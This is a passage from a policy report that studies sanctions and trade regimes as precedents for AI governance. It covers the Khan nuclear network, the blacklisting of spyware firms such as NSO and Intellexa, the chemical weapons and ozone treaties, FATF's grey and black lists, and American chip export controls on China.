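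Sanctions on any one of these firms would have achieved little. Each made only a fraction of the order, the network could take the work elsewhere, and a front company can reopen under another name. Unlike Toshiba, the firms did not depend on American customers. In March 2003 the United States sanctioned Khan's laboratory over missile dealings with North Korea. The laboratory had little American business to lose, and that autumn another cargo of centrifuge parts left Dubai for Libya.

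Intelligence agencies did far more damage to the network. By 2000 the Americans had partly penetrated it, and Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer who supervised the work at SCOPE, later said he had been helping the CIA. The agencies watched for several years while sales continued, which was a serious drawback, but by the time they seized that cargo, aboard the BBC China, they had evidence that governments could not easily dismiss. American officials confronted Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf. Libya gave investigators details of its purchases as part of its disarmament. The Malaysian operation shut down, Malaysia detained Tahir, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004. However, the searchers had missed a container of parts on the ship, and it reached Libya in March.

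Few of the participants paid a heavy price.

| Participant | Where | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A. Q. Khan | Pakistan | Pardoned, then about five years of house arrest |
| B. S. A. Tahir | Malaysia | Four years' detention without trial |
| Urs Tinner and his brother Marco | Switzerland | About four years and three and a half years, already served before trial |
| Gotthard Lerch, a German engineer | Germany | Five and a half years, partly served before trial |
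| Gerhard Wisser, who arranged the South African work | South Africa | 18 years, suspended |

Evidence was one problem, partly because the Swiss government destroyed many of the files on the Tinners, saying they contained weapon designs too dangerous to keep. Malaysian police accepted that SCOPE had believed it was making parts for the oil and gas industry. Khan also had political protection as a national hero in Pakistan, which never let foreign investigators question him. The United States still relied on Pakistan for the Afghan war and did not insist.

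RUSI finds that no network quite like Khan's has appeared since. But arrests could not undo his sales, and Iran went on to develop at least ten centrifuge models.

### Resolution 1540

Malaysia had no law that required a licence for SCOPE's parts. In April 2004 the UN Security Council tried to close such gaps with Resolution 1540, which binds all UN members, including those outside the NPT. States must make it a crime for private individuals and organisations to make, acquire, transport or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or to help or finance anyone who does. States must also secure dangerous materials and control exports, including goods passing through their ports. Pakistan, then a member of the Council, voted in favour after objecting that the Council was legislating for the whole world.

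The resolution covers people who act without a state's lawful authority. Pakistan maintains that Khan was one of them, although he ran a state laboratory. If a government secretly approved sales like his, a duty to prosecute smugglers would hardly restrain it.

The Council set no penalty for states that fail to comply. A committee collects their reports and helps them find technical assistance, but it does not investigate violations. By 2022, 185 of the 193 UN members had reported at least once. Those reports mostly describe laws, which may go unenforced. Japan had a licensing system in 1981, but nobody in it checked what Toshiba Machine was shipping. More states have outlawed the weapons than control the brokering, transit and financing that Khan's network relied on in Dubai. If states had a similar duty to police AI developers, they would probably pass laws much faster than they built up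 inspectorates able to enforce them.

Three of the governments whose territory Khan used eventually passed export control laws: Pakistan in 2004, the United Arab Emirates in 2007 and Malaysia in 2010. Malaysia's parliament acted six years after the resolution and only days before the prime minister was due at a nuclear security summit in Washington.

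## Spyware companies: blacklisting sellers of software

Spyware companies are the closest precedent for sanctions on AI developers, because they too sell software that can be useful or dangerous depending on who uses it. They deliver much of it over the internet, so port inspectors can't check it as they could have inspected Khan's centrifuge parts in Dubai or Malaysia. A government that wants to stop the trade therefore has to act against the sellers or the buyers.

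Commercial spyware gives its operator control of another person's phone. Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group, can infect a phone without its owner tapping on anything. The operator can then access live calls, location records and chats on encrypted apps, according to Stars and Stripes (2025). NSO says its clients are governments fighting terrorism and crime. Some of these governments have also used Pegasus against journalists, lawyers and political opponents.

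### A rule in the making

In July 2021 a group of news organisations published the Pegasus Project, an investigation that started from a leaked list of about 50,000 phone numbers thought to interest NSO's clients. No treaty restricted the spyware trade, and governments began to work out a rule only after the scandal.

Biden administration officials disclosed in 2023 that spyware had also targeted at least 50 American government employees abroad, though news reports disagree about which company made it. In March 2023 President Biden barred federal agencies from using commercial spyware that threatened national security or that foreign governments had misused. That month eleven governments, including those of the United States, Britain and France, promised in a joint statement to prevent misuse of spyware at home and its export to likely abusers.

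In February 2024 Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process, a series of talks on commercial hacking tools among governments, technology companies, researchers and campaign groups. The talks produced a code of practice in April 2025. About twenty governments, not including Israel, initially endorsed it. They pledged to put their own use of such tools under legal oversight, control exports and consider a seller's record before buying. The code is voluntary and sets no penalties.

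Under these texts taken together, governments should use spyware lawfully, and companies should not sell it to governments that will use it against their critics. None of the texts bans spyware. The United States first blacklisted spyware companies sixteen months before Biden's order, and that penalty helped to create the rule that followed.

### The American measures

In November 2021 the Commerce Department put NSO and a second Israeli company, Candiru, on the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Adds NSO Group and Other Foreign Companies to Entity List* (2021) says they were listed because they had supplied spyware to governments that used it against officials, journalists, academics and embassy workers. NSO replied that it was "dismayed" and that its technology supported American security, according to OCCRP's *U.S. Blacklists Pegasus Spyware Producer* (2021).

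Later measures mainly targeted Intellexa, a group of companies that sells Predator spyware. Tal Dilian, a former commander in Israeli military intelligence, founded the group in 2019. Axios' *Treasury sanctions Intellexa spyware consortium in unprecedented move* (2024) describes the sequence of events up to March 2024, and Security Affairs reports how many people had faced visa restrictions by September 2024.

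| Date | Measure | Targets |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Entity List | NSO and Candiru |
| July 2023 | Entity List | Four Intellexa companies |
| February 2024 | Visa restrictions | People who misuse spyware or profit from its misuse (thirteen by September) |
| March 2024 | Asset freeze | Dilian, his associate Sara Hamou and five companies |
| September 2024 | Asset freeze | Five more people and one company |

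An Entity List designation is much weaker than an asset freeze. The Commerce Department by default refuses licences to send American goods, software or technology to NSO, but Americans may still buy NSO's products or the company itself. The Treasury's freeze on Intellexa prohibits both kinds of purchase and also covers any company at least half owned by those it names. Foreign banks that handle transactions for them risk secondary sanctions. *Treasury Sanctions Members of the Intellexa Commercial Spyware Consortium* (2024) describes the goal as "not to punish, but to bring about a positive change in behavior". Members of Congress had pressed unsuccessfully for years for the same sanctions on NSO.

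### NSO's decline and sale

NSO did badly after the listing. It defaulted on $500 million of debt, and in 2023 creditors foreclosed on its parent company, The Record reports. Omri Lavie, one of its founders, then took control. NSO had about 700 employees in 2022 and between 350 and 380 a few years later, according to the news summary service AllMind AI. The Israeli business site CTech reports that NSO lost $9 million in 2023 and $12 million in 2024, which left it with $5.1 million in the bank.

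The listing was only one of NSO's problems. The Star's *NSO Group burned up most of its cash* (2021) cites financial documents showing that the company had already spent most of its money that year trying to build a business beyond Pegasus. Since 2019 it had dropped at least seven customers whose contracts brought in $80 million to $100 million a year. WhatsApp was suing NSO for hacking WhatsApp users, and Apple sued within weeks of the listing.

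Israel also reportedly cut the list of countries where its companies could sell hacking tools from 102 to 37 that November. Saudi Arabia and Mexico were among those it dropped. AllMind AI reports that NSO charged European governments a standard price of $7 million, while Saudi Arabia paid $55 million and Mexico $61 million. Losing customers like these may well have cost NSO more than losing American supplies. As in the Toshiba affair, American pressure probably worked largely by giving the seller's own government a reason to tighten its controls.

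Even so, NSO kept its technical capacity. It spent $59 million on research and development in 2024, up from $52 million the year before. Clients also kept using Pegasus. Panagiotopoulos (2026), in *Despite Spyware Attacks on Its Own Officials, EU Response Falls Short*, reports that someone used it to hack Stelios Kouloglou while he sat on the European Parliament's committee of inquiry into spyware. Parliament set up that committee in March 2022, four months after the listing.

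The Entity List made it harder for NSO to buy things but didn't prohibit any hacking, whereas the WhatsApp lawsuit led to a court order that did. A jury awarded WhatsApp about $167 million in punitive damages in 2025, and NSO's chief executive, Yaron Shohat, testified that he didn't think the company could pay anything. In October the judge cut the damages to $4 million but ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp's users, according to Kovacs (2025), in *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*.

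The same month, CTech's *NSO to be acquired by U.S. investors* reported that a group led by the Hollywood producer Robert Simonds had agreed to buy NSO for tens of millions of dollars. A buyout in 2019 had valued the company at about $1 billion. NSO confirmed the sale and said its headquarters would stay in Israel under Israeli regulation, according to heise online's *US investors take over spyware manufacturer NSO Group*.

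NSO's new president, David Friedman, a former ambassador to Israel under President Trump, promised to work to get the company off the blacklist (Kahana's *Ex-US ambassador targets Biden blacklist in first day as NSO president* (2025)). NSO had already spent at least $7.6 million on lobbying from 2020 to 2024, by Tech Policy Press's count. It was still blacklisted in May 2026, when Rep. Summer Lee demanded an explanation of the company's ties to the administration (*Rep. Summer Lee Demands Answers from Dept. of Commerce* (2026)). The Commerce Department made no changes to the Entity List between October 2025 and June 2026, according to Zawya's *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek*, and no removal of NSO has become public since.

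### Candiru, Intellexa and the use of other names

Candiru took its current name, Saito Tech, before it was blacklisted. The company had changed its registered name several times before 2021, but the Commerce Department listed the old names along with the new one, so the changes gave it no protection. The restrictions evidently affected Candiru, because it paid a Washington law firm between 2021 and 2024 to seek its removal from the list and access to controlled American items, according to lobbying records cited by Tech Policy Press.

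Intellexa was better protected, since Dilian had spread the business over several countries before any sanctions were imposed. According to the Treasury, a Hungarian company developed Predator until the work moved to North Macedonia. A Greek company exported the group's surveillance tools, and two Irish ones held assets and distribution rights. The journalists' consortium ICIJ found that Dilian and Hamou had also used Cyprus as a base. In September 2024, the Treasury also sanctioned a company in the British Virgin Islands that had allegedly handled tens of millions of dollars. The ownership rule is meant to cover new companies of this kind automatically, but a bank can apply it only if it knows who the owners are.

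According to The Record's *Treasury removes sanctions for three executives tied to spyware maker Intellexa*, American officials said that Intellexa kept selling after the first freeze in March 2024, and researchers found signs that summer of new customers in countries including Angola, Madagascar and the United Arab Emirates. In 2025 the security company Recorded Future, which owns The Record, found that use of Predator appeared to have slowed, though operators were still active in Iraq and probably Pakistan. Sanctions may have contributed to the slowdown, but Intellexa had also changed how it named its internet domains, so the researchers may simply have been detecting less of the activity.

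In December 2025, Google's security analysts wrote that Intellexa had evaded the restrictions and was still selling spyware. Amnesty International and its partners found that the company's clients were still using its Predator software against activists and journalists.

Greece eventually went further than the United States could when one of its courts convicted four executives linked to Intellexa, among them Dilian, in February 2026. Their offences included illegal access to computer systems, and they face up to eight years in prison, according to *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware* (Rijtano, 2026). The journalist Thanasis Koukakis, one of the victims, had waited almost five years for the verdict.

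### Relief without an explanation

On December 30, 2025, the Treasury lifted its sanctions on three of the seven people it had named over Intellexa: Hamou; Merom Harpaz, a senior executive; and Andrea Gambazzi, whose company held the rights to distribute Predator. Dilian and the others stayed on the list. Bloomberg Government's *US Lifts Sanctions on Trio Accused of Work on 'Predator' Spyware* (2025) notes that this partly reversed the first American sanctions imposed over the misuse of spyware.

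The official notice gave no reason. The Treasury told Reuters the removals were part of its normal administrative process, according to The Hacker News (2025). Apostol (2025), in *U.S. Treasury Lifts Sanctions on Executives Previously Linked to the Intellexa Company*, adds the justification that the three had separated themselves from the group.

If they had, the Treasury was right to remove them. But it published no evidence of the separation, and it acted within four weeks of the reports by Google and Amnesty. Five Democratic senators complained in a letter (U.S. Senate, 2026) that the Treasury had also ignored a request from both parties' committee staff for a briefing on Intellexa's evasion. Lifting sanctions encourages others to comply only if they can see what earned the relief, and nobody outside the Treasury could tell what these three had done.

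The administration still uses sanctions against the wider trade in hacking tools. OFAC's notice *Cyber-related Designations; CAATSA* (February 2026) covers people linked to an exploit broker, a dealer in ways to break into software.

### Governments as customers

Meanwhile, American agencies were buying spyware themselves. The FBI bought a Pegasus licence in 2019 and says it only tested the software. In 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) revived a contract with Paragon, a company founded in Israel that an American private equity firm had bought in late 2024. Paragon's Graphite spyware can also infect phones without the user tapping anything. The Department of Homeland Security confirmed in April 2026 that ICE was using Graphite but refused to give Congress its legal analysis.

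The Commerce Department had not blacklisted Paragon, and Biden's order prohibits only spyware that poses certain risks, so the contract may well be lawful. Yet Rijtano lists Paragon's product among those used against journalists and activists in Europe. Foreign governments can reasonably conclude that Washington objects to particular sellers more than to the spyware trade itself. Even NSO has argued in court that an American law enforcement or intelligence agency could foreseeably use Pegasus.

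European governments have also sent mixed messages. After the September 2024 sanctions, Sophie in 't Veld, who had worked on the European Parliament's inquiry, joked that the United States should sanction EU governments too, because they had given Intellexa tax breaks, contracts and export licences. The EU has no law specifically on spyware misuse, although Panagiotopoulos counts at least 18 EU officials and 10 members of the European Parliament among the targets. In 2023 the Parliament called for stronger safeguards and a fund for victims' legal costs, but three years later neither existed.

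### Did blacklisting shrink the trade or move it?

When the United States added NSO to the Entity List, John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto research group that investigates spyware, predicted a "dramatic chilling effect on investors". He was right about NSO for several years. The default, the foreclosure and the low sale price suggest that lenders and buyers saw the company as a bad risk, even though the listing did not prohibit lending to it.

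The effect on investors in general looks much weaker. In *Mythical Beasts and where to find them*, Messieh (2024) mapped 435 companies, investors and other entities in 42 countries for the Atlantic Council. The think tank's 2025 update identified 20 more American investors, for a total of 31. Better research may explain part of that increase, but the increase is hard to reconcile with investors leaving the business. Investors could also see that Paragon, which had stayed off the blacklist, had found an American buyer and an American government customer.

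Blacklisting probably weakened NSO and raised Intellexa's costs but barely reduced demand. Nobody knows how much spying it prevented, because a client that loses one supplier can often turn to another. It might have achieved more if the governments behind the joint statement had imposed the same sanctions and stopped buying from companies with a record of abuse. The Greek convictions and a Polish investigation suggest that prosecutors can reach both buyers and sellers, but slowly. Polish prosecutors charged nine people over the use of Pegasus only in December 2026, three years after the government concerned lost power.

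Phone makers keep repairing the flaws that spyware exploits, so clients need a supplier that stays in business, which makes sanctions on sellers worthwhile. Elina Castillo Jiménez of Amnesty told Starks (2026), in *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*, that keeping NSO's Pegasus running takes close, continuous work with the customer. NSO denies that it can see what its clients collect, which Tusk disputes. An AI company that runs its models on its own servers has similar control and can cut off a customer, but it cannot cut off users of an open-weight model it has published.

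## Treaties and blacklists that penalise outsiders: chemicals, ozone and money laundering

A government can ignore the code of practice on spyware without penalty, because the governments that endorsed it never agreed to restrict trade with those that didn't. Two older treaties, on chemical weapons and the ozone layer, do limit their members' trade with non-parties. Governments have also penalised outsiders without a treaty, by publishing lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering.

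### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect on April 29, 1997. Its members may not develop, make, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and they must destroy any they have. Many ingredients of these weapons also have civilian uses, so the convention sorts dangerous chemicals into three lists, called schedules, with different rules for each.

| Schedule | What it covers | Trade with non-parties |
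|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weapons agents such as sarin, and chemicals with hardly any peaceful use | None since April 1997 |
| 2 | Chemicals with some industrial uses, such as thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both inks and mustard gas | None since April 2000; before that, exports needed a certificate of peaceful use |
| 3 | Chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, an ingredient of plastics | Exports need a certificate of peaceful use |

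The strictest rules cover the chemicals that outsiders need least. Each member may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, according to *Controlled Chemicals*, a guide by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention's inspections. A non-party therefore loses little when it is excluded from this trade. The ban on trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-parties matters more to industry, and the three-year delay gave governments time to join before it began. Schedule 3 covers the largest volumes, but American rules in the eCFR, the online federal code, require only a certificate for exports to non-parties.

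The convention began with 87 members and had 193 by 2024. It is hard to say how many joined because of the trade rules, since most governments had no chemical weapons and little reason to refuse. The strongest evidence that the rules had an effect comes from the United States. Its chemical manufacturers warned that they could lose as much as $600 million a year in exports if the country stayed out, and the Senate approved the convention five days before it took effect. The trade rules have not persuaded Egypt, Israel or North Korea to join. Egypt has linked its refusal to Israel's nuclear weapons, which matter much more to it than access to industrial chemicals.

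These rules depend on whether a state has joined, not on whether it complies. OPCW (2024) reported that 128 members, or 66%, had laws covering all the basic measures, while 29 had none. About 70% had laws that fully covered the reporting of transfers. Syria joined in 2013 and kept using chemical weapons. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how Russia shielded it with vetoes in the Security Council. The other members did not suspend any of Syria's rights under the convention until April 2021, when they suspended some of them.

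### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other gases that damage the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet radiation. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. A country that refused to give them up would still benefit from everyone else's cuts and could also attract factories from countries that agreed to the limits.

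Article 4 of the protocol deals with both problems by restricting trade. Members had to ban imports of the main CFCs from non-parties as of January 1, 1990, according to the current text published by the UN Environment Programme, *Article 4*. The 1987 version also barred developing-country members from exporting them to non-parties starting in 1993, and an amendment extended this to all members. The article also provided for a ban on importing products containing the gases, such as refrigerators, so a non-party could lose customers for its manufactured goods as well as its chemicals.

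As members added gases to the protocol, they extended the trade restrictions to those gases. According to a note from the early 1990s by the Global Atmosphere Division, a British government office, a state that did not ratify an amendment counted as a non-party for the gases that amendment covered. But a non-party could escape the ban by supplying data showing that it followed the rules, so conduct mattered more than it does under the chemical convention.

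### How joining became the better choice

The economist Scott Barrett has argued that trade restrictions like these can create a tipping point. When few countries are members, joining means giving up trade with most of the world, but once most countries have joined, a country has to join to keep that trade.

Take a small country that is deciding whether to join. Let T be the value to it of foreign trade in the restricted goods, m the members' share of the world market, and K the cost of complying, for instance by refitting factories. Assume that it trades with members and non-parties in proportion to their market shares. If it stays out, it loses m × T. If it joins, it pays K and loses its trade with the remaining non-parties, (1 − m) × T. The benefit to the ozone layer drops out, because one small country barely affects it. Joining is the better choice if

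m × T > K + (1 − m) × T

which is the same as

m > 1/2 + K / (2 × T)

With made-up values of T = 100 and K = 20, the tipping point is 60%.

| Members' share of the market | Cost of staying out | Cost of joining | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30 | 20 + 70 = 90 | Stay out |
| 55% | 55 | 20 + 45 = 65 | Stay out |
| 60% | 60 | 20 + 40 = 60 | No difference |
| 70% | 70 | 20 + 30 = 50 | Join |
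| 55%, and a fund pays 15 of the 20 | 55 | 5 + 45 = 50 | Join |

Once more than 60% of countries have joined, each new member makes staying out more expensive for the countries that remain outside. A treaty with the same trade ban but a smaller membership would tend to lose members. If T were only 20, the tipping point would be 100%, and no country would ever join because of the ban.

The protocol's negotiators avoided a weak start by providing in Article 16 that it would take effect only when at least eleven ratifying parties accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the gases. In this model, a two-thirds share makes joining the better choice for any country whose compliance cost is less than a third of the trade at stake. The first members had to join for other reasons. The United States and western Europe, which consumed much of the total, joined on that basis.

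Poorer countries had done little of the damage and would find the changes expensive. The protocol gave those with low consumption ten extra years to make the cuts. In 1990 the members also agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund, through which richer members pay developing countries' additional costs of complying. Its budget for the first three years was $160 million, with another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since received more than $4 billion. In the model, the fund lowers K, and so lowers the share of the market that the treaty needs before joining is worthwhile.

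Every UN member had joined the Montreal Protocol by 2009, so there are few cases in which its ban on trade with non-members hurt anyone. This makes the ban's effect hard to separate from that of the fund for developing countries or of new refrigerants, which made compliance cheaper than many companies had expected. The discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica had also alarmed governments before they signed. The ban probably mattered most to countries that exported refrigerators and other goods to members. Smuggling became a problem in the 1990s, and members now have to license imports and exports of the gases, as the WTO's *Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer* describes. The overall result is still very good. Projections cited in the encyclopedia article *Montreal Protocol* show the ozone layer returning to its 1980 level by about 2040 over much of the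 world and 2066 over Antarctica.

### The money-laundering lists

The G7 countries set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989. It issues 40 recommendations, not backed by a treaty, on how governments should keep criminals, terrorists and weapons programmes from moving money through the financial system. Its 40 members decide by consensus which countries to list, according to a guide from Uganda's Financial Intelligence Authority (2025). More than 200 jurisdictions belong to its wider network, and experts from other governments evaluate each one.

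The evaluators judge a country's laws and, separately, how well they work. FATF's *High-risk and other monitored jurisdictions* sets out several ways to fail, such as falling well short on 20 or more recommendations, or achieving little on at least 6 of 11 practical goals. A country that fails has a year to improve before FATF decides whether to list it. If it has not done enough, FATF agrees an action plan with its government and puts the country on a public list of "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", usually called the grey list. To get off the list, the country must complete all or nearly all of the plan and then host assessors, who check that the reforms are under way.

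The black list is for the most serious cases. FATF asks governments to have their banks examine dealings with listed countries more closely and, for the worst, to apply countermeasures. In October 2026 the list consisted of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, with countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026).

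Grey-listing has force because banks worry about their own regulators, although it does not itself restrict any transaction. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) explain in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* that many banks build official country ratings into automated systems, which they update when FATF publishes its lists. Customers in a grey-listed country may then face more questions and slower payments, or lose their accounts because checking them costs the bank more than they bring in.

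### What grey-listing costs

The best-known estimate comes from an International Monetary Fund working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), which studied emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. It found that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP around the time of listing, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4.6% to 10.5%. Foreign direct investment accounted for about 3 percentage points of the fall. To avoid mistaking a general downturn for an effect of the list, Kida and Paetzold used a statistical method called lasso to choose from 2,842 possible control variables, such as credit ratings and American interest rates.

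The percentages refer to quarterly GDP, so a country that produces $10 billion a quarter would receive about $760 million less in a quarter. During the global financial crisis, only about one in four of the emerging and developing countries in the data had a bigger quarterly fall. When Kida and Paetzold used only the quarters closest to the announcement, the estimate dropped to between 4.8% and 5.8%. Listed quarters made up only 0.7% of their observations, and several earlier studies had found little or no effect.

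Lagarda and Verastegui, writing for the Inter-American Development Bank, found a smaller fall in inflows, of 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. Their data covered 45 listed countries, compared with 28 in the IMF paper's main analysis. They also found a sudden drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points on the date of publication, which other economic trends would be unlikely to cause. Their estimate therefore seems the safer guide. It is still large enough to worry a finance minister, particularly because inflows recovered only 40% to 70% of the loss after a country left the list.

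### How countries get off the list

By October 2024 FATF had publicly identified 112 countries and territories, and 85 of them had made the necessary reforms and left the process, according to *"Black and grey" lists*, a page by Madagascar's financial intelligence unit, SAMIFIN. That is 76%, whereas UN sanctions succeed in coercing a change of behaviour only 10% of the time.

The comparison is biased in FATF's favour, because a grey-listed government has already promised to cooperate and is asked to provide laws and supervisors, not to give up a weapon. But FATF also handles relief much better than most senders of sanctions. Each country gets a written plan, and the assessors' visit leads to a decision at the next meeting, so q, the chance that compliance brings relief, is high.

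Leaving can still take years. The Diplomat's *Philippines Removed From Watchdog's Money-laundering 'Grey List'* (2025) reports that the Philippines was on the grey list from June 2021 to February 2025. Its president banned the offshore gambling companies that had particularly concerned FATF. Monaco, listed in June 2024, came off in October 2026 with Bulgaria, Ivory Coast and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Of the 22 places on that June's list, FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026), 18 remained. Ghosh and Strohecker's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* (2026) reports that Vietnam stayed on with a warning about slow reform. Iran and North Korea have been on the black list for well over a decade.

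### Objections to the lists

Poor countries have carried much of the burden. Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags* counted 12 African countries on the grey list in 2025 and only three places in the Global North (Bulgaria, Monaco and the British Virgin Islands). Governments with few trained supervisors find the standards hard to meet. Lagarda and Verastegui found that the fall in inflows was concentrated in emerging and developing economies.

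FATF changed its criteria in October 2024. It now gives priority to reviewing its own members, rich countries, and countries with more than $10 billion in financial assets, and it mostly leaves out the UN's least developed countries unless they pose a significant risk (FATF, 2024). The list has been slow to reflect the change. FATF added Laos and Nepal in February 2025, after evaluations under the old rules, and seven of the 22 places on the June 2026 list were least developed countries.

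Another complaint is that governments reform only on paper. Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues, cited by Lagarda and Verastegui, argue that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance and harm their economies. Bolivia, which FATF listed in 2011 and again in 2025, may be an example. The round of evaluations that began in late 2025 gives more weight to whether controls work in practice. The two economic studies measure money flows rather than crime, and Lagarda and Verastegui say their results do not show whether laundering fell. Some of the missing money may have moved to informal channels or cryptocurrency.

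FATF also treats powerful countries more leniently. It has grey-listed a few of its own members, including Turkey and South Africa, but never a G7 country. Tom Keatinge, quoted in RUSI's *FATF Unveils New ‘Gray List’ Criteria, Easing Pressure on Poorer Countries* (2024), wants higher standards for the international financial centres that still facilitate illicit flows. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 over the war in Ukraine but has put it on neither list, despite Ukraine's repeated requests to blacklist it. Listing needs consensus, so a country with a few allies among the members is unlikely to be listed.

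### What gives the penalty its force

For these penalties to work, outsiders must want something that the members control. Almost every government wants access to international banking, and exporters of refrigerators wanted customers in rich countries. The chemical convention gives its members much less leverage, since it barely restricts the chemicals that industry uses most. Even the threat of losing access to banking puts little pressure on North Korea, because most foreign banks already avoid it.

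The members also have to hold most of the market, or outsiders can trade with one another. The Montreal Protocol made this a condition of taking effect. FATF started with the countries whose banks and currencies everyone else uses, which is also why it struggles to discipline them. A bank in Manila has to care how banks in New York judge the Philippines, but hardly any bank could give up its American customers because of a bad evaluation of the United States. An AI agreement could have the same difficulty if the states that controlled most of the compute were also the most likely to break the rules.

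Finally, someone has to check compliance, and a stricter test takes more work. Membership is easy to verify, but Syria could trade as a member while it used chemical weapons. Reports of production and trade are better evidence of conduct, though governments can falsify them. FATF's evaluations are the most thorough, with a ten-day visit followed by at least six months of drafting and review, but people still complain about reforms that exist only on paper. Some AI proposals copy the trade restrictions. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes one in which certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Certification would need a test that can keep up with AI developers, who may release several new models in the time FATF takes to evaluate one country.

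## Chip export controls on China, 2022 to 2026

Restricting trade in compute is useful only if a shortage of chips slows AI development. The largest test so far is the American effort, begun in October 2022, to keep advanced AI chips and the machines that make them out of China. This effort serves American security policy rather than enforcing any agreed rule on AI. China has signed no agreement limiting its models, and American companies train models at least as powerful. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) states that they are meant to limit China's ability to obtain technology for modernising its military. The controls therefore aim to constrain China, much as CoCom's lists constrained the Soviet Union.

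### Where suppliers can cut the chain

Several countries contribute to every advanced AI chip. Nvidia, the largest designer, develops the circuits in California using mostly American software. TSMC in Taiwan then makes the chip by printing those circuits onto silicon wafers with light, a process called lithography. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Finally, a packager joins the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep the processor from sitting idle.

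Some of these stages are chokepoints, controlled by so few firms or states that they can cut others off.

| Stage | Main suppliers | China's position in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD | Huawei and others had competitive designs |
| Fabrication | TSMC | SMIC made chips several years behind TSMC's best |
| Lithography | ASML of the Netherlands, the only maker of EUV machines | No EUV machine in production use |
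| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, Micron of the United States | CXMT was trying to catch up |

The United States directly controls only part of this chain. It claims authority over much of the rest through the foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to a chip made abroad if its maker used certain American technology, software or equipment, as practically every advanced chip plant does. When the United States put two Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries, 13 organisations in all, on the Entity List in October 2023, it told foreign foundries (factories that make chips for other companies) that they too would need a licence to supply those organisations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

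TSMC can't easily ignore such an order, because it needs American machines and customers. Restricting lithography machines required more diplomacy. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China, and in 2023, after American pressure, the Netherlands and Japan also restricted some older equipment.

### The rules of 2022 to 2024

The October 2022 rule covered chips that met or exceeded two limits, one for processing performance and one for the speed at which a chip exchanges data with others. The rule measured performance as trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers being processed. Nvidia's A100 scored 624 × 8 = 4,992, just above the limit of 4,800, and its connections ran at 600 gigabytes a second, exactly the limit.

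The controls covered only chips that reached both limits, so Nvidia slowed the connections and left the processor almost unchanged. Chinese companies could legally buy the resulting chips, the A800 and H800, for about a year. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 model, which surprised the industry at the end of 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

The October 2023 rule removed the test of connection speed, so a chip with slower links was no longer exempt. It also added a measure of performance per unit of chip area, to stop buyers combining many small chips. Nvidia responded with the H20, which had about 15% of the H100's processing performance but faster memory. The H20 was poor for training models but quite good for running trained ones, which often depends more on memory speed.

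In December 2024 the United States extended its export controls to high-bandwidth memory, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. It added 140 organisations to the Entity List at the same time, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules*. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) also extended American authority over foreign-made chipmaking equipment.

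### Looser and tighter again

American policy has since changed direction several times.

| Date | What the United States did | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips | Tighter, but never enforced |
| April 2025 | Required a licence for the H20 | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser |
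| August 2025 | Let H20 sales resume in return for 15% of the revenue | Looser |
| November 2025 | Suspended a rule covering affiliates of listed companies | Looser |
| January 2026 | Opened the way for sales of the more powerful H200 | Looser |
| November 2026 | Restricted Chinese use of chips in foreign data centres | Tighter |

The largest concession came in January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that licences would be refused and introduced case-by-case review. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* puts the new ceiling at just under 21,000 on the performance scale, more than four times the old limit of 4,800. Nvidia's H200 scores about 15,800, nearly seven times the H20's score.

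Under the conditions in the Federal Register, a seller could ship at most half as much of a product to China as it shipped to American customers, and buyers had to screen for unauthorised remote users. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the United States raised tariffs on chips of the same class at the same time. The chips had to pass through the United States on their way to China, so the government could use the tariffs to take a share of the sales.

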